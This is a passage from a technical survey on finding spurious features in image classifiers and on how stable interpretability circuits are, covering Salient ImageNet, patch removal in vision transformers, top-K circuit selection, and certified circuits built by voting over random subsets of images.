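Neuhaus and colleagues object that the neurons in Salient ImageNet are often near-duplicates. In Singla and Feizi's own network, they counted how often the same photograph was among the five top images of two different neurons for one class. The worst class had 28 such cases. Three of the five neurons for "badger" had exactly the same five top images. For the five leading directions in the same network, the worst class had 10 cases of a shared photograph.

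Neurons with the same top images may still respond differently to other photographs. But the workers saw only the top images, so they had almost the same evidence for all three badger neurons. The extra votes therefore added little information about what else the network uses. By contrast, one of the leading directions for "king snake" was for hands, which none of the five neurons had revealed.

Workers also gave opposite labels to neurons with similar pictures. Four of the five neurons for "groom" had similar images and heatmaps, but the workers called three of them spurious and one semantic. The vote was 4 to 1 for one of these four neurons and 3 to 2 for the other three, so one worker voting differently could have reversed any of those three labels.

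Neuhaus and colleagues avoid such inconsistencies by requiring their two labellers to agree. However, the second labeller checked only the features that the first had marked as spurious, so this guards against features wrongly marked as spurious but not against spurious features that the first labeller missed. Treating neurons with a 3 to 2 vote as undecided would be a simple improvement to Salient ImageNet.

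The groups also disagree about noise. Neuhaus and colleagues rightly point out that noise on spurious and core regions had similar effects overall, and that this leaves it unclear whether any cue alone is enough to produce the class label. In the "drake" experiment, the duck was still in the photograph, so the result shows that the network often fails without clear water, but not that it would label an empty pond "drake".

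A classifier may label a feeder "hummingbird" even when no bird is present, yet still recognise a hummingbird well without a feeder. Adding noise to the feeder would then barely lower accuracy, and only photographs of feeders alone would reveal the problem. An auditor needs both tests, because the noise test detects failures when a cue is missing and the photographs detect failures when the cue appears without the object.

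These tests measure how much damage a spurious feature does, not whether it is spurious. Still, the search for harmful features found cues that the votes had missed. Of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, 46 had no spurious neuron in Salient ImageNet. A classifier may still depend on an object's surroundings even if workers judge the top five neurons of its class to be semantic.

### Removing patches from a vision transformer

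Noise and black patches both add something new to the image, and a classifier may react to that instead of to the missing content. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) blacked out scattered squares in photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly. The network then labelled a panda "soccer ball" and a brambling (a small finch) "crossword puzzle".

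A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, but a vision transformer takes a list of patches, called tokens, and still works if some are missing. The model that Kang and colleagues tested divides an image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They remove one patch $k$ at a time and record how far the probability of the correct class falls:

$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

ImageNet's validation images come with boxes that people drew around the object. Kang and colleagues divide the largest fall caused by a patch outside the box by the largest fall caused by a patch inside it. A value above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box. A second measure compares the average falls instead. The researchers left out 11,221 images whose boxes covered nearly the whole picture.

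The study compared three versions of the same transformer. One was trained on labelled images in the usual way, and the other two were first trained on images without labels, one using DINO and the other MAE.

| Measure and images | Usual training | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fall, all three models correct | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Largest fall, at least one model wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
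| Average fall, all three models correct | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Average fall, at least one model wrong | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that models rely more on spurious features when they misclassify an image. Their numbers only partly support this. The average measure is lower on misclassified images for two of the three models. The largest-fall measure is higher on misclassified images mainly because of small objects. For objects that fill most of the picture, this measure is also lower on misclassified images for the same two models.

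The differences between training methods are clearer. On images that all three models classified correctly, the largest-fall measure for DINO was about half that of the other two. This qualifies Wang and colleagues' inference that training data matter far more than training method. Yet "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" were the three classes with the highest values in every model. Two of these had already stood out in the earlier studies, which used quite different methods.

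The boxes are an imperfect guide to what belongs to the object. In one photograph of rapeseed, the annotator boxed a few plants, and in another, the entire field. The same yellow flowers can therefore count as part of the object in one image and as background in the next. Using outlines that follow the object more closely changed most scores by less than 0.05, but it doesn't resolve what the label "rapeseed" refers to. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked their scores against known spurious features.

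Removing one patch at a time can also understate the influence of a background. If water fills 100 patches, removing one leaves 99 that provide the same evidence, so the probability may hardly change. The test is better suited to small cues. For example, it revealed watermarks that influenced the answer more than the object did.

### What newer classifiers do

Later experiments suggest that these cues persist. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) added a final layer to CLIP and trained it on ImageNet. The layer's weights for each class started as CLIP's embedding of the class name. They then looked for unrelated phrases that the trained weights had come to resemble. For "fire truck", one was "firemen".

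To test this, they had an image generator make 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and another 1,000 of firemen with a peafowl, and checked them by hand. The CLIP classifier recognised every peafowl in the first set but only 5.3% in the second. It labelled 93.4% of the second set "fire truck", although none of those pictures contained one. Accuracy also fell for other ImageNet networks, from 100% to 30.1% for a ResNet-50 and, for two transformers, to 55.9% (ViT-L/16) and 81.5% (Swin-B). Artefacts of the generator are unlikely to explain the failure, because the networks recognised generated peafowl on their own, though the combination of firemen and peafowl is a strange one.

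Generated pictures can also replace the photographs in Spurious ImageNet. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) compared the two on four classifiers. The generated pictures triggered the wrong class more often than the photographs did for every tested class except "flagpole". Generated pictures can therefore be a harder test, though real photographs are better evidence of what happens in ordinary use.

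*Corner Cases* (2025) describes a more direct check, in which software removed the object from ImageNet photographs and filled in the gap. ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network with 85.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, still gave the original label to many of the altered images in some classes, including "snorkel", "volleyball", "canoe" and "geyser".

Models that combine images and language also react to an object's surroundings. *SpurLens* (2025) tested several on the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet. A language model proposed 32 possible cues per class, and the study measured how much better each model recognised the object when a cue was present. For "American alligator", the largest difference was 24.7 percentage points for Llama 3.2, with lily pads, and 17.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, with water. For "indigo bunting", a small blue bird, no model showed a difference above 6.7 points.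 These figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the largest of 32 and some differences arise by chance. They also may not apply to the newer models that have since replaced those tested.

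## How a class circuit is selected, and why it changes with the images

Before anyone can label a neuron semantic or spurious for a class, a method has to pick it out of the thousands in the network. Singla and Feizi took the five neurons with the highest average contribution to the class score. Anani and colleagues build whole class circuits similarly, using a rule called top-K selection. The rule always returns the same circuit for the same photographs, but a slightly different set can produce a different one.

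### Scoring, averaging and ranking

Top-K selection begins by giving every neuron a score on every image in the concept dataset. It then averages each neuron's scores over the images:

$$\bar{s}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_j(x_i)$$

Here $s_j(x_i)$ is the score of neuron $j$ on image $x_i$, and $n$ is the number of images. The rule then ranks the neurons within each layer by their average scores and keeps the top fraction K. For ResNet-101 with K set to 0.4, the circuit contains about 102 neurons from the first block, 205 from the second, 410 from the third and 819 from the fourth, or 1,536 in all.

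The scores don't determine K, so Anani and colleagues try many values and check how well the resulting circuits classify. They use one value for all layers, which they list as a limitation. The rule therefore selects the same fraction of neurons in early layers as in late ones, even though early neurons mostly respond to simple patterns, such as edges and colours, that many classes share.

The study compares three scores. The activation score is the average size of a neuron's activation. It doesn't use the class weights, so a neuron that is very active on crocodile photographs gets a high activation score even if it lowers the classifier's output for the crocodile class.

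The relevance score estimates how much the neuron contributes to the class score. A simple version multiplies the activation at each position $p$ of the neuron's grid by the gradient of the class score there, and adds up the results:

$$s_j(x) = \sum_p A_{j,p}(x)\,\frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial A_{j,p}}$$

For a neuron in the last block, this sum equals $w_{kj}\phi_j(x)$, the neuron's exact contribution. For earlier neurons it is an estimate, because the gradient describes the effect of small changes and the later layers may respond differently to large ones.

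The rank score orders the neurons by activation on each image separately and then combines the orderings. A neuron with a very large activation on one photograph therefore only ranks first for that photograph, no matter how large the activation is. Like the activation score, the rank score can favour neurons that are active on almost any photograph.

Relevance gave the most accurate ordinary circuits (those found by top-K selection alone). The best ones classified 83% of the ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 80% for activation and 81% for rank. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, relevance reached 60%, activation 20% and rank 24%. An earlier version of the paper reported 47% for rank on ImageNet, so the 81% is less certain than the other two ImageNet figures.

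### How a bird neuron gets in

Suppose birds appear in $m$ of the $n$ crocodile photographs, and a bird neuron scores $h$ on each of these and zero on the rest. Its average is $mh/n$. If the lowest average that earns a place in the circuit is $c$, the bird neuron gets in whenever

$$h > \frac{n}{m}\,c$$

If birds appear in five of 50 photographs, the neuron needs a score of more than ten times the cutoff on those five. This is possible because the activations in these networks have no upper limit. They also can't fall below zero, so under the activation score the other 45 photographs can't add negative scores.

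A neuron that scores slightly above the cutoff on all 50 photographs can have the same average as the bird neuron. Replacing one of the five bird photographs with one that has no birds lowers the bird neuron's average by a fifth, which may be enough to remove that neuron from the circuit. The same replacement barely changes the other neuron's average.

Using the median score instead of the average would exclude this bird neuron, since it scores zero on most photographs. But the median would also exclude a neuron for teeth if most of the crocodiles had their mouths shut.

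### Neurons near the cutoff

A neuron that doesn't depend on a few unusual photographs can still be unstable if its average is close to the cutoff. The fourth block has so many neurons that the averages of the 819th and 820th are probably almost equal, but with K at 0.4 the circuit includes only the 819th.

Neurons near the cutoff swap more easily when their scores vary more from image to image. If neuron $j$'s scores have standard deviation $\sigma_j$, their average over $n$ independent images has a typical error of $\sigma_j/\sqrt{n}$. When the standard deviation is as large as the long-run average, the typical error with 50 images is about 14% of that average. A neuron whose long-run average is within 14% of the cutoff could then easily land on either side of it.

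The rule keeps a fixed number of neurons, so each one that enters the circuit replaces another. A neuron can therefore drop out even if its own score hasn't changed.

Suppose two neurons both respond to a crocodile's scales and have nearly the same average. Adding a few close-up photographs may put the first neuron above the cutoff and the second below it. The neurons in the circuit change, but the circuit still contains one for scales. An unstable neuron is therefore not necessarily spurious, and two circuits with different neurons may encode much the same thing.

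Researchers usually measure the agreement between two circuits with the Jaccard index, called the overlap here. It is the number of parts the circuits share, divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. If 82 of the 819 neurons are replaced by others, the overlap is 737/901, or 0.82.

The overlap between two circuits is hard to interpret without a chance baseline. Two random selections of a fraction K of the same parts overlap by about $K/(2-K)$, which is 0.25 for K = 0.4 and 0.54 for K = 0.7. Ordinary relevance circuits were most accurate on ImageNet at K = 0.7, where an overlap of 0.56 would be barely better than chance.

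### Circuits made of connections

Most measurements of circuit overlap are of circuits made of connections rather than neurons. Language-model researchers developed this kind of circuit, and *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) applies it to vision transformers.

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which move information between image patches, and an MLP block, a small network that processes each patch separately. Every head and MLP block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and later heads and blocks take their input from it. A connection is the contribution that one head or MLP block makes to the input of a later one.

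To find the connections for "zebra", Żukowska and colleagues take photographs of zebras and copies from which software has removed the zebra and filled in the gap. They run the transformer on both. For each connection, they can then choose whether it carries the value from the original $x$ or from the altered copy $\tilde{x}$. The input to part $v$ becomes

$$\text{in}_v = \sum_u \big( i_{uv}\,r_u(x) + (1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde{x}) \big)$$

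where $r_u$ is the output of an earlier part $u$, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the connection is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. The search starts with all connections in the circuit and switches them to the altered copy one at a time. If the score for "zebra", compared with that of competing classes, hardly suffers, the connection stays out. Żukowska and colleagues also merge the inputs of all heads in a layer, which divides the number of connections to test by roughly the number of heads.

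A circuit of neurons shows which parts matter, and a circuit of connections also shows where each part sends its information. For example, a head might send information about stripes to one later part and information about grass to another. The search can then keep the first connection and drop the second. Żukowska and colleagues report that their circuits are up to ten times sparser than those of earlier methods and still preserve the classification.

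Żukowska and colleagues also use the circuits to change what a model does. In a typographic attack, someone adds text to an image so that CLIP predicts a class that doesn't match the picture. They find the circuit through which the text acts and suppress the activity that the attack adds to it. This is some evidence that the connections contribute to the error, rather than just being active when it occurs.

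However, their circuits are too coarse to separate a teeth neuron from a bird neuron, because the smallest parts are whole heads and MLP blocks. In their test of a vision transformer, Anani and colleagues counted each of an MLP block's 768 output channels as a neuron, for a total of 9,216 neurons across 12 blocks.

The altered copies still contain the background, so a connection that carries only information about grass has nearly the same value in both runs. Switching between these values makes little difference, so the search tends to remove the connection even if the classifier relies on grass. Its absence from the circuit is therefore not evidence that the classifier ignores the background. Top-K selection avoids this problem because it scores neurons only on the original photographs.

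Żukowska and colleagues describe their circuits as the first of this kind for vision transformers. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) had already used the connectivity between neurons to build a circuit for each visual concept, so the claim holds only if "this kind" means circuits defined by connections in the residual stream.

### How circuits change with the data

Anani and colleagues base their argument that ordinary circuits are unstable largely on studies of language models, which use prompts instead of photographs. A typical task is verb agreement, in which the model should continue "The book on the table" with a singular verb. Each prompt has a counterpart, such as "The books on the table", that has a different correct answer. A connection's score is how much the model's answer changes when researchers replace the connection's value with its value on the counterpart.

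Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced the instability through each step of the selection. They first calculated exact scores for single prompts in GPT-2 small, an early language model, by changing one connection at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often about half its average. With edge attribution patching (EAP), a faster method that estimates the same effect from gradients, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. Some of the variation therefore comes from how the model treats different prompts, and some from the estimate.

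They then tested whole circuits with three small language models and three tasks. They selected the circuits with EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP that averages gradients over several steps between a prompt and its counterpart. For each task, they repeated the selection on 100 bootstrapped datasets, each drawn from the original prompts with replacement, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They also tried fresh prompts from a similar source, and paraphrases.

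| Change to the data | Mean overlap between circuits | Share of prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | 0.561 | 44% |
| Fresh prompts from a similar source | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections. Bootstrapping disturbed the circuits more than fresh prompts did, which is surprising because two bootstrapped datasets should in theory differ about as much as two fresh ones of the same size. Part of the gap may come from differences in the tasks or datasets. For example, the paraphrases covered only two of the three tasks.

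Many of these circuits also reproduced the model's behavior poorly, so circuits that work well may be more stable than these results suggest. Some were also very small. When Méloux and colleagues varied the settings for one Llama model, the circuits had between 3 and 33 connections. Replacing one connection in a circuit of six lowers the overlap to 0.71.

How the scores were combined also mattered. For a task about completing a range of years, the team compared each of that model's circuits with a reference circuit. Summing the scores over the prompts, which gives the same ranking as averaging, produced a circuit with an overlap of 0.571. Taking the median instead, with the other settings unchanged, reduced the overlap to 0.086.

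Méloux and colleagues argue that these problems can affect any method that scores parts on single inputs, combines the scores over a limited dataset and then applies a hard cutoff. Top-K selection for image classes does all three. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap across at least 100 bootstrapped datasets exceeds 0.8. A class circuit that keeps 70% of the neurons would pass this test more easily than a language circuit that keeps a few hundred of 32,491 connections.

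They also caution that the overlap counts all parts of a circuit equally. The important connections might stay the same while only unimportant ones change, which would be much less worrying than a change in the important ones.

### A steadier score, and prompts that use different circuits

If part of the variation comes from the estimate, a better estimate should reduce it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose one. Like EAP-IG, their method moves the input from the counterpart to the prompt in $K$ small steps (here $K$ is not the fraction kept). At step $k$ it records the activation $a^k$ of a connection and the gradient $g^k$ of the model's answer with respect to that activation. The two methods combine these values differently:

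$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K-a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k)$$

EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, so if the activation stays constant for most of the path and jumps at the end, the early gradients still count even though the activation wasn't changing. CEAP weights each gradient by the change in activation at that step. Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is the sum of several branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by the size of their effect, while EAP-IG can get the order wrong.

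To test the new score, they drew four subsamples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task, found a circuit from each subsample, and calculated the overlap for all six pairs. Across four language models and three tasks, the CEAP circuits overlapped about as much as the EAP-IG circuits or more. Both sets of circuits reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well, so CEAP's stability didn't come from consistently selecting irrelevant connections. At least some of the instability in earlier studies therefore came from the score those studies used.

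Wu and colleagues also found that circuits vary with the prompt's template (a fixed sentence pattern with changing words), and a better score can't remove this variation. They took 1,000 prompts for the same task, written in different templates, and identified a circuit for each one. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Circuits also differed between templates in the other tasks and in a second model.

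This appears to conflict with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. The difference may arise because they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. Two datasets with a similar mix of templates can produce similar averages even if no single prompt uses all the connections in the average.

The same could happen with photographs. A classifier may use partly different neurons to recognise a crocodile on a riverbank and one with only its eyes above the water. A circuit selected from 50 photographs of both kinds would then combine two sets of neurons, and which neurons it included would depend on how many photographs were of each kind. A semantic neuron could drop out when a few photographs of one kind replaced some of the other. Larger samples would make the proportions vary less, but the circuit would still combine both sets.

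### The analyst's choices

Two analysts studying the same model and task may find different circuits because they choose different settings. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured this for GPT-2 small on one task, working out who receives an object in a sentence with two names. The study varied seven choices, including the method for scoring connections, the value that replaces a removed connection and the measure of the circuit's quality. Every option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations that could be run, 7,561 produced a circuit.

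The median overlap between two of these circuits was 4%. Chance would give only 0.3% for circuits of 200 connections, the median size, so the analysts would not be choosing at random, but they would agree on very little.

Mahale also turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Each statement gave the circuit's size class and whether most of the circuit lies in the early, middle or late layers. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs of setting combinations. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers.

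Mahale compared the real circuits with random ones that had the same numbers of connections. Among circuits of equal size, the real ones produced different statements in 27.5% of pairs and the random ones in 42.3%. When he included pairs of unequal size, the random circuits produced different statements in 67.7% of pairs, less often than the real ones. This is because random circuits of 1,000 or more connections touch every head and block in the model, so they all produce the same statement.

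Even this comparison averages over circuit sizes that behave differently. Real circuits disagreed less often than random ones at 10 connections (45% against 73%) but more often at 500 (43% against 14%). These figures concern the statements, not the circuits' overlap, so they don't show how often individual connections swap.

Random seeds, which determined the sample of prompts, had almost no effect on the statements. Comparing only pairs with the same seed lowered the rate of disagreement from 73.2% to 73.1%, while fixing the measure of quality lowered it to 59.4%. This is consistent with the finding that circuits change with the data, because a statement about early or late layers can stay true even when many individual connections change. But a statement that holds on new data may still change under a different method. Mahale tested only one model and one task, and nobody has published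 a comparable grid for image classifiers.

Selection can include repeated sampling to address the variation that comes from the data. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes a method for language models that uses bootstrapping to find connections with consistent scores. Combined with two changes to how the method then chooses among these connections, bootstrapping produced circuits that matched the models' behaviour better than earlier methods did on several tasks.

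## Voting over random subsets of the images

Anani and colleagues also build repeated sampling into the selection and calculate a limit on how much the result can change when someone edits the concept dataset. Their method only needs to run the selection rule and record which neurons it returns, so it works with top-K selection under any of the three scores and with other rules.

### Deleting, selecting and counting

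The method deletes each image from the concept dataset with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then runs the selection rule on the remaining images and records the selected neurons as a circuit. It repeats this $n$ times, starting from the full dataset each time, and counts how many of the $n$ circuits contain each neuron.

The count estimates the neuron's inclusion probability $q_j$, which is the chance that the rule selects neuron $j$ on a random subset. A threshold $t$ turns this probability into one of three decisions:

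$$\text{decision}_j = \begin{cases} \text{in} & \text{if } q_j > t \\ \text{out} & \text{if } 1 - q_j > t \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For image classifiers, the defaults are $p = 0.6$, $t = 0.95$ and $n = 1{,}000$, with 50 images per class. The average subset keeps 20 of the 50 images, and most keep between 13 and 27. A neuron is in the circuit if its inclusion probability is above 95% and out of the circuit if it is below 5%.

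The certified circuit contains only the neurons labeled "in". Both "out" and an abstention exclude a neuron, but "out" means that the rule almost never selects it, while an abstention leaves its status undecided.

Different neurons fill the last places in a layer on different subsets, and if none of them is selected on at least 95% of the subsets, all of them are left out. The certified circuit is therefore usually smaller than the ordinary circuit for the same K.

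### A worked example

Suppose a concept dataset contains 50 photographs of crocodiles, and the rule selects every neuron whose average score exceeds 0.4. (In top-K selection, the cutoff shifts from subset to subset.) A teeth neuron scores 1 on 40 photographs and 0 on the other ten, so its average is 0.8. A bird neuron scores 5 on the five photographs with birds and 0 on the other 45, so its average is 0.5. The rule selects both neurons on the full dataset.

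On average, a random subset keeps 16 of the 40 photographs with teeth and 4 of the 10 without. The teeth neuron misses the cutoff only if the subset has at most two photographs with teeth for every three without. This happens in fewer than one subset in 100,000, so the circuit includes the teeth neuron.

For the bird neuron, let $b$ be the number of bird photographs in the subset and $m$ the number of other photographs. The neuron's average over the subset is $5b/(b+m)$, which exceeds 0.4 when $m < 11.5\,b$. Each photograph stays in the subset with probability 0.4, so $b$ and $m$ follow binomial distributions.

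| Bird photographs left | Probability | Other photographs allowed | Chance of staying within that limit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.078 | none (never selected) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.259 | up to 11 | 0.022 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.346 | up to 22 | 0.914 | 0.316 |
| 3 | 0.230 | up to 34 | 1.000 | 0.230 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.087 | any number | 1.000 | 0.087 |

The products add up to 0.639, so the bird neuron gets about 639 of 1,000 votes. A majority vote would keep it, while the threshold rule abstains. Anani and colleagues report that the threshold also gives more accurate circuits than a majority vote.

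The example also shows why a majority isn't enough for stability. Replacing one of the five bird photographs with one that has no birds lowers the inclusion probability to 0.49, so the majority vote drops the bird neuron. Ordinary selection also drops it, because the neuron's average is now exactly 0.4. The threshold rule abstains both before and after the replacement.

At these settings, a neuron that scores zero on all but five photographs can never pass, however high those five scores are, because 7.8% of the subsets ($0.6^5$) contain none of the five, more than the 5% the threshold allows. With nine such photographs, the share falls to 1%. A bird neuron with high enough scores could then pass even if only nine of the 50 photographs contained birds.

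### Testing 3,840 neurons at once

A thousand subsets give only an estimate of the inclusion probability, so a neuron with 960 votes might have a true inclusion probability of 0.94. Anani and colleagues therefore apply a statistical test to the votes. They take the test from SegCertify, which Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) designed for networks that label every pixel of an image (*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*). SegCertify adds random noise to an image many times and gives a pixel a label only if more than a share $t$ of the noisy copies produce that label. In the circuit version, neurons replace pixels, the concept dataset replaces the image, and deleting images replaces adding noise.

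Fischer and colleagues introduced abstention because one unstable pixel can ruin a guarantee for the whole image. They simulated 100 pixels, one of which had five times the error rate of the others. A method that treated all 100 labels as a single answer failed almost as soon as there were any errors. Another, which tested each pixel separately but required all of them to pass, failed once the bad pixel became too unreliable. With enough samples, SegCertify could abstain on the bad pixel and certify nearly all the others. Circuits have the same problem, since two random subsets of the images will hardly ever produce exactly the same 1,536 neurons.

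The test uses one batch of subsets to guess whether the neuron is in or out, and a separate batch to check the guess. If it used the same batch for both, a chance surplus of votes would produce the guess and then count as evidence for it. Reusing the batch would rarely change a decision, though, because with only two possible answers and a threshold of 0.95, the same votes can't come close to certifying both.

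For a neuron with the guess "in", the test calculates how likely a count at least this high would be if the true inclusion probability were only 0.95. If this likelihood is small enough, the neuron passes. Accepting a 0.1% risk of error for each of 3,840 neurons could lead to an average of almost four wrong decisions per class. Anani and colleagues avoid this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk by the number of tests:

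$$\frac{0.001}{3{,}840} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{-7}$$

The risk that a class has any wrongly certified neurons is then at most 0.1%. Across the 100 classes in the experiments, the risk of at least one such error could be as high as 10%.

The correction makes the test much stricter than the threshold of 0.95 suggests. By the binomial formula, a neuron needs at least 982 of 1,000 votes to pass, compared with 971 without the correction. A neuron with a true inclusion probability of 0.97 is above the threshold but passes only about 1% of the time. At 0.98 it passes just under 40% of the time, and at 0.99 it almost always passes.

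As Fischer and colleagues note for pixels, the vote may abstain either because the neuron really is below the threshold or because the samples don't provide enough evidence that it is above. More subsets help only in the second case. Fischer and colleagues also use Holm's correction, which starts with the neuron that has the strongest evidence and relaxes the requirement slightly after each one that passes. This keeps the overall risk the same and leads to fewer abstentions.

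A neuron that gets every vote passes once $t^n$ is below the corrected risk, which takes only 296 subsets at $t = 0.95$. Anani and colleagues calculate that 1,000 unanimous votes would be enough for any threshold up to 0.985.

Because each run draws new subsets, a neuron with an inclusion probability near 0.98 may pass in one run and fail in the next on the same dataset. To measure this effect, Anani and colleagues ran the whole procedure 40 times for each of 100 classes. Two circuits for the same class overlapped by 0.973 on average. Even in the ten least stable classes, the overlap stayed above 0.95.

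### The cost of 1,000 subsets

Anani and colleagues timed the method for one class on ResNet-101 with one graphics card. Finding one ordinary circuit took 1.007 seconds, and repeating this for 1,000 subsets took 1,007 seconds. Most of this time is spent running the network on the photographs and calculating gradients.

A neuron's score on one photograph doesn't depend on which other photographs are in the subset, so the network has to produce the scores only once, as a table with 50 rows and 3,840 columns. For each subset, the program then only has to apply top-K selection to that subset's rows. This reduces the total time to 2.42 seconds, about 2.4 times as long as one ordinary circuit takes.

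Anani and colleagues report running times that increase from 1.01 seconds for 100 subsets to 1.62 for 500 and 2.42 for 1,000, although they describe the running time as independent of $n$ in practice. If this trend continues, 10,000 subsets would still take less than half a minute, so an analyst who wants fewer abstentions can easily use more votes.

This shortcut works only for rules that score each image separately. The search that Żukowska and colleagues use for connections, for example, would have to start again for every subset, because each decision depends on the ones before it.

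### How far an edit can move the vote

Voting over random subsets also limits the effect of editing the concept dataset. Suppose someone replaces one of the 50 photographs, and we use the same coin tosses to decide which positions to delete from the old and new datasets. With probability 0.6, the tosses delete the position where the photographs differ, so the two subsets are identical and the rule selects the same neurons on both. The circuits can differ only in the other 40% of cases, so no neuron's inclusion probability can change by more than 0.4.

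With $r$ edits, the tosses delete all the affected photographs with probability $p^r$. If $q_j'$ is the inclusion probability on the edited dataset, then

$$|q_j' - q_j| \le 1 - p^r$$

The same argument applies when someone adds or removes a photograph. An added photograph has no counterpart in the old dataset, but the two subsets are identical whenever the tosses delete it. Removing a photograph is the same case with the old and new datasets swapped. The method can therefore cover additions and replacements even though it only deletes images.

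Now take a neuron with an inclusion probability above $t$. After $r$ edits, the rule still selects it on more than half of the subsets if

$$t - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p^r \ge 1.5 - t$$

Solving for $r$ and rounding down gives the certified radius:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - t)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With the defaults, this is $\log 0.55 / \log 0.6 = 1.17$, so the radius is 1. With $p = 0.99$ and the same threshold, the quotient is 59.5 and the radius is 59.

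The formula comes from work on malware. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to protect detectors that read a program as a sequence of bytes, which an attacker can fool by inserting, deleting or replacing bytes. The method runs the detector on many copies of the program, each with random bytes deleted, and takes a majority vote. With a deletion probability of 0.995, it classified 96.5% of test files correctly, compared with 98.9% for an ordinary detector, and the median certified radius was 137 bytes. Huang and colleagues proved the bound using the longest sequence of bytes that two files share, because the order of bytes matters in a program. Order doesn't matter for average scores over photographs, so the coin-toss argument is enough here.

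Huang and colleagues also had to train their detector on files with missing bytes, since ordinary networks often perform poorly on damaged input. Top-K selection needs no such training because it can average over 20 photographs as easily as over 50.

The bound holds for any selection rule and any new photograph, including one that shows no crocodile. It covers edits to the dataset used to find the circuit, whereas other work certifies a fixed circuit against small changes to the input images.

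If the only edits are removals, the guarantee holds for more of them. Subsets of the old dataset that lack all $r$ removed photographs are distributed exactly like subsets of the new one, and they make up a share $p^r$ of all the old subsets. A neuron that misses at most 5% of all the old subsets can therefore miss at most $0.05/p^r$ of these. With four removals and $p = 0.6$, that is 39%, so the neuron keeps its majority, but with five removals it could lose its majority. Huang and colleagues give separate formulas for such restricted edits, but Anani and colleagues use only the formula that covers every kind of edit.

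### Why larger radii need more images

A radius of 1 is small. An earlier version of the paper on certified circuits gave five edits as an example of a meaningful radius, while a later version gives one edit. Raising the threshold at $p = 0.6$ doesn't raise the radius above 1, because even a threshold of almost 1 gives a quotient of only 1.36. A larger radius needs a higher deletion probability, which leaves fewer images in each subset. The table shows the effect for 50 photographs and a threshold of 0.95.

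| Deletion probability | Certified radius | Average number of photographs left | Share of subsets with none left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 20 | almost 0% |
| 0.85 | 3 | 7.5 | 0.03% |
| 0.95 | 11 | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 0.99 | 59 | 0.5 | 61% |

The last row can't be a useful guarantee. With a radius of 59, someone could replace all 50 crocodile photographs with pictures of fire engines, and every certified neuron would still have to keep its majority. This happens because the formula doesn't include the number of images. It treats the empty dataset like any other subset, so at $p = 0.99$ most of the votes come from empty subsets.

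If more than 5% of the subsets are empty, a neuron can reach 95% of the votes only if the rule selects it even when given no images. With 50 photographs, keeping the share of empty subsets below 5% requires a deletion probability $p$ below about 0.942, which limits the radius to 9. With 1,000 photographs and $p = 0.99$, a subset contains ten photographs on average, and almost no subset is empty. A radius of 59 then allows edits to about 6% of the dataset.

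Anani and colleagues found the same dependence on dataset size when they varied the radius with K fixed at 0.6. With 50 photographs, the method's abstention rate rose to between 50% and 75% of neurons at large radii, while with 500 it stayed below 30% at every radius up to 11. They conclude that the size of the concept dataset limits the radius, which is consistent with the arithmetic.

Empty subsets are a problem in their experiments with GPT-2 small, where the parts are connections and the dataset for each task contains 100 prompts. They report radii of 42, 50 and 59, all of which require $p = 0.99$. A subset then contains one prompt on average, and 37% of subsets contain none. The published algorithm does not redraw empty subsets. If empty subsets count as votes, a connection can pass only if the rule selects it even when there are no prompts.

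Redrawing the empty subsets would invalidate the formula. Most subsets would then contain only one or two prompts, and replacing 59 of the 100 prompts would put a new one in about 70% of the subsets. A connection's inclusion probability could then fall by about 0.7, far too much to guarantee a majority. Anani and colleagues note that the largest radius does not reduce accuracy on these tasks, but that radius is weak evidence that the circuits are stable.

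### What the theorem guarantees

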